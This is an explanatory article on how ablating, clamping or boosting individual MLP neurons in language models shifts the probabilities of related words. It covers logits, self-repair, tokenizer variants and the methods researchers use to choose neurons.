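# Do neuron-level interventions in language models affect families of semantically related words?

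## What is a neuron in a language model, and how can it be switched off or turned up?

A language model is a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Part of the computation happens in MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which each contain thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron's activation on a given input is a single number. Researchers can overwrite that number while the model runs and see which words become more or less likely.

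Suppose a researcher finds a few neurons that make "dog" more likely after a phrase such as "She went for a walk with her", and switching them off lowers the probability of "dog". If the probabilities of "dogs", "puppy", "cat" and the Spanish "perro" also fall, the neurons contribute to predicting all of these words, but they don't necessarily represent the concept of a dog. "Dogs" might fall because it contains the letters of "dog", and "cat" because it appears in many of the same sentences. A change crude enough to damage the model in general would probably lower the probability of every word that suits the sentence.

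*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) distinguishes intervention from probing, in which a researcher trains a separate classifier to recover some property of the text from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. Similarly, someone might work out from the ripples on a pond which block letters fell in, even though the pond doesn't represent the word. If a researcher changes only the activation and the output changes with it, the activation has a causal effect on the output. Working out what the activation represents takes a further inference, which depends heavily on which other words the intervention affected.

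### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a language model works on. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, parts of words and symbols. "Dog", "dog" and "dogs" usually have separate entries in that vocabulary, and nothing in the entries marks them as related. A word that is rare in the training text, as "perro" may be for a mostly English model, is often split into two or more tokens. A researcher who wants the word's probability then has to either use the probability of the first token alone or multiply the probabilities of all its tokens.

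The model converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

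$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output, $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output and $r^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector. So the stream at any depth is a plain sum of everything that the components have added so far. After the last layer the model multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A single vector added to the stream can therefore shift many logits at once, and if some words lose probability, others must gain it.

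### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

In older transformers, a neuron computed one weighted sum of the stream and set negative results to zero (the ReLU function). *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested layers in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate. These layers did somewhat better, though Shazeer did not claim to know why. One of the designs, SwiGLU, is now common. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use it.

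A neuron in a SwiGLU layer has three weight vectors. Two of them, the gate vector and the input vector, determine its activation. The third is its output vector. If $x$ is the residual stream at one position, rescaled to a standard size, then neuron $i$ has the activation

$$h_i(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x),$$

and the whole layer adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i h_i(x)\,w_{\text{out},i}.$$

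Swish is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$. It is nearly $z$ for large positive $z$ and nearly zero for large negative $z$, and in between it dips slightly below zero. The formula leaves out constant "bias" terms, which some models don't have.

A neuron's output vector is the same for every input, and only its multiplier, the activation, changes. Neurons are therefore convenient to intervene on, because a researcher can remove or enlarge a neuron's whole contribution by changing one number.

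Some studies use "neuron" or "unit" for something different, a coordinate of the MLP's output or of the residual stream. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many neuron activations as MLP output coordinates to account for the model's behaviour.

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or add nothing. A gated neuron can also subtract the vector in some contexts, because the second factor, $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$, can have either sign, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. With a gate value of 3, the activation is about 5.7 for an input value of 2 and about −5.7 for an input value of −2. A slightly negative gate value reverses the signs and shrinks the result, so a gate value of −1 and an input value of −2 give roughly +0.5.

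These small reversed activations can matter. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches "again" and a few similar tokens. In 67.7% of cases its gate was positive and its input negative, so it lowered the score of "again", typically where the next word was an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In another 17.34% both values were negative, which made the activation positive. In the strongest of these cases, "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, for example after "once". Looking only at the largest positive activations would have missed this pattern, because they came from cases where both values were positive, and the texts in those cases had nothing obvious in common.

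### Ablation, clamping and boosting

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. The weights and the other neurons in the same layer don't change. Later layers run as usual, but on a stream that lacks the vector this neuron would have added.

However, zero may be an unusual value for that neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not guaranteed to be neutral. If a neuron normally has a value around 0.4, later layers have trained with that constant contribution, and removing it may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the words under study. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is considered the more aggressive method.

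Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of texts, which removes the neuron's response to the particular input but keeps its constant contribution. If a neuron averages 0.4 and rises to 6 where "dog" is likely, zero ablation removes 6 times its output vector and mean ablation removes 5.6 times. The result depends on the reference set. An average over sentences about pets would leave much of a pet neuron's contribution in place, unlike an average over general web text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) took means over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. It also covers resample ablation, which inserts the component's value from another input, and optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

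The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ran a grammar test under both methods and correlated the drops in performance. The correlation was 0.988 or higher in Llama, Mistral and three other models, but 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. The models with high correlations had average activations very close to zero, so the two methods had nearly the same effect. These figures are a rough guide for neurons at best, because the "units" in that study need not be MLP neurons and its mean was a single average over all units in all layers. Mean ablation still did some damage, reducing performance by 7.88% when applied to the selected units and by 5.82% when applied to random ones.

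Either kind of ablation removes both poles of a neuron. Clamping, which holds an activation at a chosen value or within chosen bounds whatever the input, can be more selective. Researchers can also clamp one of the quantities that go into the activation. For example, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) clamped only the negative values entering the activation function in a small group of neurons. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) and grammar both got worse, far more than when random neurons were clamped the same way.

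Researchers commonly boost a neuron's activation in one of two ways. They can set it to a fixed high value, which forces the neuron on wherever they apply it, even at positions where it would have been inactive. They can also multiply the activation, which exaggerates the neuron's existing pattern. With a factor of 2, an activation of 3 becomes 6 and an activation of zero stays zero. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, and a negative factor makes the neuron subtract what it would have added. "Turning up" a neuron with two poles is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies a direction.

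Arora and colleagues scaled one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron can evidently have a large effect, but this one had the highest attribution score in its group, and most neurons presumably have much weaker effects.

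The effect of switching off a neuron also depends on the text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. So ablating a "dog" neuron on text where it is barely active will probably show no effect, and that result is weak evidence about what the neuron does.

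### Measuring the change

KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change after an intervention. If $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ before the intervention and $Q(t)$ its probability after, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of $P(t)\log(P(t)/Q(t))$, which is zero when nothing has changed. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure damage, for instance to check that setting weights to their overall mean does about as much harm as setting them to zero. KL divergence doesn't show which words' probabilities changed. If "dog" drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and "cat" rises from 0.3 to 0.6, it is about 0.21, and it would be the same if "cat" were replaced by an unrelated word such as "carburettor". To study word families, researchers also have to look at individual logits or probabilities.

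Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next, so a perplexity of 5 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Shazeer's switch from ReLU to SwiGLU lowered perplexity on held-out text from roughly 5.35 to 5.13. If an ablation raises perplexity sharply on all kinds of text, it has damaged the model generally, and a fall in the probabilities of "dog" and "puppy" is then weak evidence that it affects those words specifically.

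### Kinds of word family

"Related words" covers several relations, and they differ in what a shared effect would show.

| Relation | Example for "dog" | What the two words share |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | dogs | Spelling and nearly all of the meaning |
| Derivation | doglike | Spelling and part of the meaning |
| Synonym | hound | Most of the meaning |
| Category member | cat | A category (pets, mammals) |
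| Topical associate | leash | The situations in which people mention them |
| Translation | perro | Meaning, in another language |

"Puppy" doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. It names a kind of dog, so it is closer in meaning to "dog" than "cat" is, but it isn't a synonym. A fall in "dogs" alone is the least informative result, because either similar spelling or related meaning could explain it. A fall in "hound" or "perro" is more informative, because neither is spelled like "dog". Some translations do share a spelling, though. "Animal" is spelled the same in English and Spanish, so an effect that carries over from one language to the other might depend only on spelling.

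A word form is the written word regardless of its meaning, and a sense is one of its meanings. "Bank" is one word form with at least two senses, a financial one and a river one. If silencing some neurons lowers the probability of "bank" equally after "She deposited the cheque at the" and "They fished from the river", the effect probably depends on the word form. If the probability of "bank" falls only after the first sentence, and that of "lender" falls there too, this suggests that the effect depends on the sense. Researchers can therefore use ambiguous words to vary the meaning while keeping the form fixed, and synonyms to vary the form while keeping the meaning fixed.

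### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interventions are harder to interpret when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example in a language model comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic. In a small model with a single layer, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Ablating that neuron would affect four unrelated sets of tokens, and a researcher who tested only Korean words might take it for a Korean neuron. How common polysemantic neurons are in current models has been disputed since October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main meaning (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*).

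One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Unrelated concepts would then share some neurons. This works if few concepts are active at a time, because the combinations then rarely interfere with each other.

Polysemanticity is not the same as superposition, though people often confuse the two. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features. Only one feature is present at a time, and each has a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training would favour the neuron with two meanings even though nothing is in superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just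 neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, such as when features are cleanly separate directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the activations of 512 neurons and obtained between 512 and 131,072 features, many of them easier to interpret than the neurons. Researchers can turn up features, as they can neurons. For *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), a 24-hour public demonstration, Anthropic boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. A question about how to spend ten dollars produced a recommendation to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. That feature was a specific combination of neurons,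 so the demonstration doesn't show what boosting any one of them would have done.

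## Why does changing one neuron move several related words at once?

The model computes all its logits (about 50,000 in GPT-2) from the same residual stream, so changing one neuron changes nearly every logit at least slightly. The logits of tokens with similar unembedding vectors change by similar amounts. Later layers can amplify or counteract this effect, and the way the tokenizer splits words can make it look wider or narrower than it is.

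### From activation to logit

The unembedding matrix contains one vector for each token. Before using it, the model normalises the final residual stream, which mostly means dividing it by a measure of its own size. Let $r$ be the final stream, $S$ the number that the model divides by, and $u_t$ the unembedding vector of token $t$, with the fixed weights of the normalisation multiplied in. The token's logit is then

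$$z_t = \frac{u_t\cdot r}{S}.$$

Since $r$ is a sum, each neuron's share of the logit is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with $u_t$, divided by $S$. If a researcher changes the activation of neuron $i$ by $\Delta h_i$ and everything else stays the same, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z_t \approx \Delta h_i\,\frac{w_{\text{out},i}\cdot u_t}{S}.$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines a component's direct effect as the part of its contribution that goes straight to the logits and not through later components. A neuron's direct effect differs between tokens only because its dot product with each token differs. If its dot product with "puppy" is 60% of its dot product with "dog", its direct effect on "puppy" is 60% as large in every sentence.

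"Dog" and "puppy" have similar unembedding vectors because they occur in similar places. Training raises a token's logit in contexts where that token comes next and lowers it where the model wrongly predicted it. Words that follow similar text need high dot products with similar residual streams, so their vectors come to point in similar directions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this process in word embedding models, older networks that learn one vector per word. Words with similar meanings and grammatical roles converge to nearby positions, which helps the network predict their shared contexts. The vectors reflect how people use words, which depends only partly on meaning. "Dog" and "cat" name different animals, but either could follow "She fed her".

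### A worked example

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only five words, a neuron's activation is 2, and $S$ is 1. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Word | Dot product | Probability at activation 2 | After ablation (activation 0) | After boosting (activation 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.076 | 0.587 |
| dogs | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.160 |
| puppy | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.088 |
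| cat | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.059 |
| table | 0 | 0.40 | 0.752 | 0.106 |

Ablation lowers the logit of "dog" by 2 × 1.0 = 2 and that of "puppy" by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Each word's new probability is its old probability times $e^{\Delta z_t}$, divided by the sum of these products over all words so that the probabilities sum to one. For "dog", this gives (0.30 × 0.135) / 0.532 = 0.076.

The probability of "table" nearly doubles, but only because the other words become less likely. The neuron's output vector has no effect on the logit for "table". A researcher who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the neuron suppresses words for furniture.

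In the last column, boosting the neuron raises the logit of "puppy" by 1.2, but its probability falls from 0.10 to 0.088 because the logits of "dog" and "dogs" rise more. The probability of "puppy" falls whether the researcher ablates or boosts the neuron. For a rare word with a dot product of 0.3, ablation would lower the logit by 0.6 but raise the probability by about 3%.

Researchers therefore need to report logits or log-odds as well as probabilities. Adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit for this reason. Researchers can also use log-odds against a fixed reference word. In this example, ablation changes $\ln(P(\text{dog})/P(\text{table}))$ by exactly −2. The reference has to be a word whose logit the intervention doesn't change. If it were "dogs", the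 log-odds of "dog" would change by only −0.2. Log-odds against all other words combined don't solve the problem, because the log-odds of "table" would still go up.

### Reading an output vector as a list of words

The direct effect depends on fixed weights, so a researcher can calculate a neuron's dot product with every token without running the model. Sorting the tokens by this number ranks them from those that a positive activation raises most to those that it lowers most. This applies the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the general form, in which the unembedding matrix converts a residual stream vector from any layer into a score for every token.

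Leaving out the weights of the final normalisation can distort the list. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that in a Gemma 2 model, these weights multiply some coordinates of the stream by about 80 and others by almost nothing, so a correct projection has to include them. The lists are less sensitive in GPT-2, where the main early study of them found that the top 30 tokens with and without normalisation overlapped by 64.5% on average.

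*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) sampled ten output vectors per layer from two models, giving 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and marked any pattern that at least four shared. They classified each pattern as semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, in WikiLM only, names. One vector in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. Another had "which", "whose", "whom" and "where".

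In WikiLM, 55.1% of the top tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. The figures for GPT-2 were 37% and 16%. For semantic patterns alone, GPT-2's figures were 24.9% for real vectors and 4% for random ones. These percentages are shares of the tokens in the lists, not shares of neurons with a clear meaning. Geva and colleagues believed the percentages were underestimates, because annotators had to judge rare words and word fragments without context.

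They also intervened on a larger GPT-2. They chose ten vectors whose top tokens included words such as "safe", "peaceful" and "thank", and fixed the corresponding activations at 3, a high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Blocking a list of banned words reduced toxicity only to 46.9%. Ten vectors picked by an automatic toxicity rating reduced it only to 52.7%, so the choice of vectors mattered a lot. The experiment shows that boosting a few neurons can change the character of a text. But the researchers measured toxicity, not the logits of "peaceful" and its relatives, so the results don't show how far the effect spread among related words.

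Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP layers build predictions mainly by promoting words. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that late layers also suppress them. In GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens became more common after the halfway point, but at the end many more neurons suppressed such a set. One promoting neuron raised the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. The suppressing neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the suppressed set, possibly because they correct for overconfidence. Ablating a suppressing neuron should make the whole family more likely, so an effect on years doesn't by itself show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses them.

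Neat lists of related words are also less typical than selected examples suggest. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) measured kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a neuron affects a few tokens strongly and most others hardly at all. Among neurons that earlier researchers had identified as having one clear concept, the median had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B. Many ordinary output vectors seem to mix several groups of words. Avrahamy and colleagues split such vectors into parts. When they removed one part, its words became 87 to 90% rarer in text decoded from the vector. Removing a different part made the same words 14 to 24% more common. The top 30 tokens of a mixed neuron may show only its strongest group.

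The direct effect may also be small for most neurons. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained three copies of a 405-million-parameter model and classified every MLP neuron. About one in twelve changed the next-token logits by at least a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits, their threshold for a clear effect. Five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Most of the others mainly affected neurons in later layers, an effect the ranked list leaves out. The models were small and used ungated neurons, so the exact proportion may not hold for current models.

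### What happens in later layers

If the altered neuron is in an early or middle layer, all later layers read a slightly different stream and may respond to it. The total change in a logit is then the direct effect plus an indirect effect. Counting only the MLP neurons $j$ in later layers, and ignoring attention and any change in $S$, it is

$$\Delta z_t \approx \underbrace{\Delta h_i\,\frac{w_{\text{out},i}\cdot u_t}{S}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta h_j\,\frac{w_{\text{out},j}\cdot u_t}{S}}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

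In the invented example, ablation lowered the logit of "dog" by 2. Now add a later neuron that becomes active when the stream points towards "dog", and suppose that its activation falls by 1.5 after the ablation. What happens next depends on its output vector:

- If the vector has a dot product of 0.8 with "leash", the logit of "leash" falls by 1.2, although the first neuron had no direct effect on it. The effect has widened from similar words to a topical associate.
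- If it has a dot product of −1 with "dog", the later neuron was holding "dog" down and now does so less. "Dog" regains 1.5, and the net fall is only 0.5.
- With the same output vector but a fall in activation of 2.5, the logit of "dog" ends up 0.5 higher than before the ablation.

Researchers have often observed such compensation and call it self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) examined it by ablating whole layers. Ablating early layers had large total effects on the output but almost no direct effect. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers made up for much, but not all, of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found the same partial compensation when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so that ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct word.

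Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. On a true-or-false task, they found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer in each of four models. They set those neurons to a series of values between their normal activation and their activation on a statement with the opposite answer, and measured how 81 later components responded. In 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed reliably and roughly linearly. Of these, 16 were relays, which pass the signal on, and 52 were counterweights, which oppose it in proportion to its strength.

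On this account, a counterweight was already pushing against the signal before the ablation and pushes less when the signal weakens, rather than switching on to repair the damage. This seems a simpler explanation than a backup system, and the straight lines also predicted intermediate values that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them. However, they chose components whose output vectors raise or lower words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may be specific to that selection. The response also levelled off when they pushed the neurons well beyond normal values. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports substantial nonlinear effects that differ between neurons. Doubling a boost may therefore not double its effect on each word.

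Projecting an early neuron onto the vocabulary can produce a plausible list of words that has little to do with what the neuron does. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls such interpretations "illusory" when a component acts mainly through later components. Some neurons affect only which tokens an attention head attends to, so their ranked word lists are a side effect. Projection also becomes less reliable further from the output. In the models of Oh and colleagues, a neuron's contribution kept about three fifths of its predicted strength after four layers and only a fifth after twelve.

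### The final normalisation

Even a neuron in the last layer has one effect that the dot product misses. *ACE* (2025) presents it as a theorem that each neuron's contribution to a logit is "strictly additive", but its proof leaves out the final normalisation. Ablation usually changes the size of the stream, and with it the number $S$ that the model divides by. If the new value is $S'$, Rushing and Nanda's formula for the change is

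$$\Delta z_t = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z_t + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the original logit and $\Delta d_t$ is the change in the direct effect. To take invented numbers again, suppose that a word has a logit of 15, that its direct effect falls by 0.5, and that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A change of 2% in the scale has cancelled more than half of the effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism could explain about 30% of the self-repair that they measured.

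Some neurons appear to work mainly through the scale. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with an unusually large output vector that was nearly perpendicular to the unembedding vectors. Its direct effect on the logits was the most uniform of any neuron in the model. When they fixed its activation at high values, $S$ rose sharply and all the logits shrank together. The ranking of the correct word hardly changed, but the probabilities became more even. After "She went for a walk with her", a neuron like this would probably lower the probabilities of "dog", "puppy" and "mother" together because all three were likely. A researcher who tracked only "dog" and "puppy" might wrongly conclude that the neuron was specific to dogs.

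### Tokens that look like related words

Some members of an apparent word family can be the same word written differently. A tokenizer may have separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", and another for each with a space in front, for up to six in total. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) examines how cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer, stores the 10,000 most frequent English words. It stores 3,784 of them as single tokens, in 4.2 forms on average, and 771 of those in all six forms.

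Variants of a single word can fill most of a ranked list of tokens. One of the ten vectors that Geva and colleagues boosted has nine forms of "thank" and "thanks" among its top ten tokens, and the tenth is "congratulations". Their annotators needed only four tokens to identify a pattern, so four spellings of one word would have been enough. If an intervention makes "dog", "Dog" and "DOG" less likely, that is evidence about only one word.

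A researcher who measures only one variant of a word can miss part of an intervention's effect. For example, an intervention may move probability from " dog" with a space to "Dog" with a capital without changing the word's total probability. Adding up the probabilities of all forms that would count as the word in that context solves this problem. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to only some forms of a word such as "on", and a neuron that raises the probability of tokens beginning with a space and lowers that of tokens that don't. Ablating that last neuron would affect thousands of words that have nothing else in common.

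The variants don't always mean the same thing, either. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) compared 100 random pairs of tokens that differed only by a space. In 53 pairs, the two tokens had very similar meanings where they first occurred in the training data. Many of the other pairs clearly differed in meaning, such as "he" as a pronoun and "he" inside "breathe".

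Words made of several tokens cause a different problem. Suppose a tokenizer splits "doglike" into "dog" and "like", and "dogmatic" into "dog" and "matic". If a researcher measures only the first token, "dog", "doglike" and "dogmatic" all have the same logit, so they move identically whatever the neuron does. One word can also have forms that share no first token. In cl100k, "together" is a single token after a space but "to" plus "gether" without one, and Land and Meister count 5,178 words that are whole in one of these two forms and split in the other.

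An ablation can change the probability of a word's first token without changing the probability of the whole word, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that "perro" consists of "per" and "ro", and that ablating a neuron for the English word "dog" halves the probability of "per" from 0.02 to 0.01. If it does so only by making "person" and "perhaps" less likely, then the probability of "ro" after "per" doubles, say from 0.4 to 0.8. The probability of "perro" is 0.008 both before and after the ablation, but the first token alone would suggest that the neuron affects the Spanish word too.

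### How much spread the vocabulary produces by itself

A neuron whose output vector was an exact copy of the unembedding vector of "dog" would represent only that token. But if the unembedding vectors all had the same length, and those of "dogs", "puppy" and "cat" had cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 with that of "dog", the neuron's direct effects on the four words would be in the ratio 1:0.9:0.6:0.4. This is the same pattern as in the worked example, which looked like a neuron for dogs and other pets.

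The same holds on average for vectors that aren't copies. Among random directions that push "dog" with a given strength, the average push on "puppy" is that strength times the cosine between the two words' vectors. Geva and colleagues' random vectors rarely produced a semantic group, but they are too weak a baseline here because nobody selected them for their effect on a particular word. Researchers who look for a dog neuron usually start with neurons that affect "dog", and those neurons tend to affect related words too.

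Seeing the same related words move together in a second model may add little evidence. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the angles between tokens' unembedding vectors are similar across most models within a family, even when the vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Two models from one family could therefore show the same pattern because their unembedding vectors are arranged similarly, rather than because their neurons are similar.

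The geometry reflects how people use the words, but it belongs to the unembedding matrix, which every neuron shares. If ablating a neuron lowers the scores of both "dog" and "puppy", this is evidence of a concept in the neuron only if "puppy" falls more than it would for some other direction that lowers "dog" equally. An experiment needs to include this comparison.

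## How are neurons chosen, and which comparisons separate a concept from a shared word?

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a researcher who wants to switch off its "dog" neurons first needs a rule for finding them. The rule partly determines what the experiment can show. Some rules find neurons that respond when "dog" appears in the input, while others find neurons that make the model more likely to output "dog". If a rule picks neurons for their effect on a list of dog words, switching them off will affect those words, whatever the neurons represent.

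### Four ways to choose neurons

Each of the common methods gives every neuron a score, and the researcher keeps the neurons with the highest scores.

| Method | Input | Score | Neurons it tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation contrast | Texts with and without the concept | How well the activation separates the two sets | Detectors of the word or its usual context |
| Gradient times activation | Prompts and a target word | Estimated effect on the target word | Neurons that help produce the word, directly or through later layers |
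| Ablation search | Prompts and target words | Measured change after switching off the neuron | Neurons that help produce or suppress the words |
| Reading output vectors | The model's weights and a target word | Dot product with the word's unembedding vector | Neurons that could raise or lower the word directly |

Activation contrast usually relies on one of two scores. One is Cohen's d, the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two sets of texts, divided by their pooled standard deviation. If a neuron averages 2 on texts about dogs and 0.5 on other texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, d is 1.5.

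*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) uses average precision instead. The researcher sorts the texts by the neuron's activation, from highest to lowest. At each text that contains the concept, they note what share of the texts so far contain it, and they average these shares. If there are two dog texts and they come first and third, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A neuron that ranks every text containing the concept above all the others scores 1. *ExpertLens* (2025) counts a neuron as an "expert" on a concept if its average precision exceeds a threshold, and tries thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.

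The texts without the concept matter as much as the texts with it. According to *ExpertLens*, average precision can separate "apple" the fruit from "Apple" the company. This presumably works only if the comparison set includes texts about the company. If the comparison texts never contain the word, a neuron that detects only the word form can also get a perfect score.

Gradient times activation estimates what ablation would do. The gradient is the rate at which the target word's log-probability changes when the activation changes slightly, so the score is

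$$\text{score}_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial \log P(\text{dog})}{\partial h_i}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 3 and each extra unit raises the log-probability of "dog" by 0.2, the neuron's score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The method takes little compute because one backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons, but the estimate is accurate only if the effect is roughly linear. Integrated gradients, the variant used in most work on knowledge neurons, averages the gradient over values between zero and the actual activation.

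Ablation search measures a neuron's effect rather than estimating it, but usually needs a separate run for each neuron. Choosing neurons by their output vectors requires no text, but a neuron whose output vector points towards "dog" may never be active where "dog" could come next.

### Detecting a word and producing it

In "She went for a walk with her dog", the model predicts "dog" at the position of "her" and receives it as input one position later. Activation contrast normally uses activations from texts that contain the word, so it tends to select neurons that are active when the model processes that word. These neurons may be inactive at "her", in which case switching them off there would not change the probability of "dog".

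Neurons that detect a concept can still influence what a model writes. *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) ranks neurons by average precision and sets the top ones to the values they typically have when the concept is present. The more neurons it sets, the more of the concept appears in the generated sentences. The argument is that a model generates text one token at a time and takes its own output as input, which links the concepts in its input to those in its output.

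Other results suggest that the link is loose. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used average precision to find neurons for five personality traits in Llama 3 8B, based on 60 questionnaire statements. They boosted the neurons for one trait, suppressed those for another, and checked both a probe's reading of the model's internal state and the trait name the model produced. The intervention shifted up to about 80% of probe readings to the intended trait, but only up to about 50% of the model's answers, and it sometimes produced a third trait. Even these shifts required a large intervention that changed the top 30% of neurons.

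Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, used Cohen's d to find neurons in GPT-2 medium that separated Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* from GPT-4's imitations of it. Ablating 50 of them raised the model's score for literary style from 0.793 to 0.997, the opposite of the expected effect. This is weak evidence, because the style score rests on surface features such as word length, and the paper gives the largest effect size as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. About 83% of the neurons in the late layers differed significantly between the two sets of texts, so statistical significance alone is too loose a threshold for choosing neurons.

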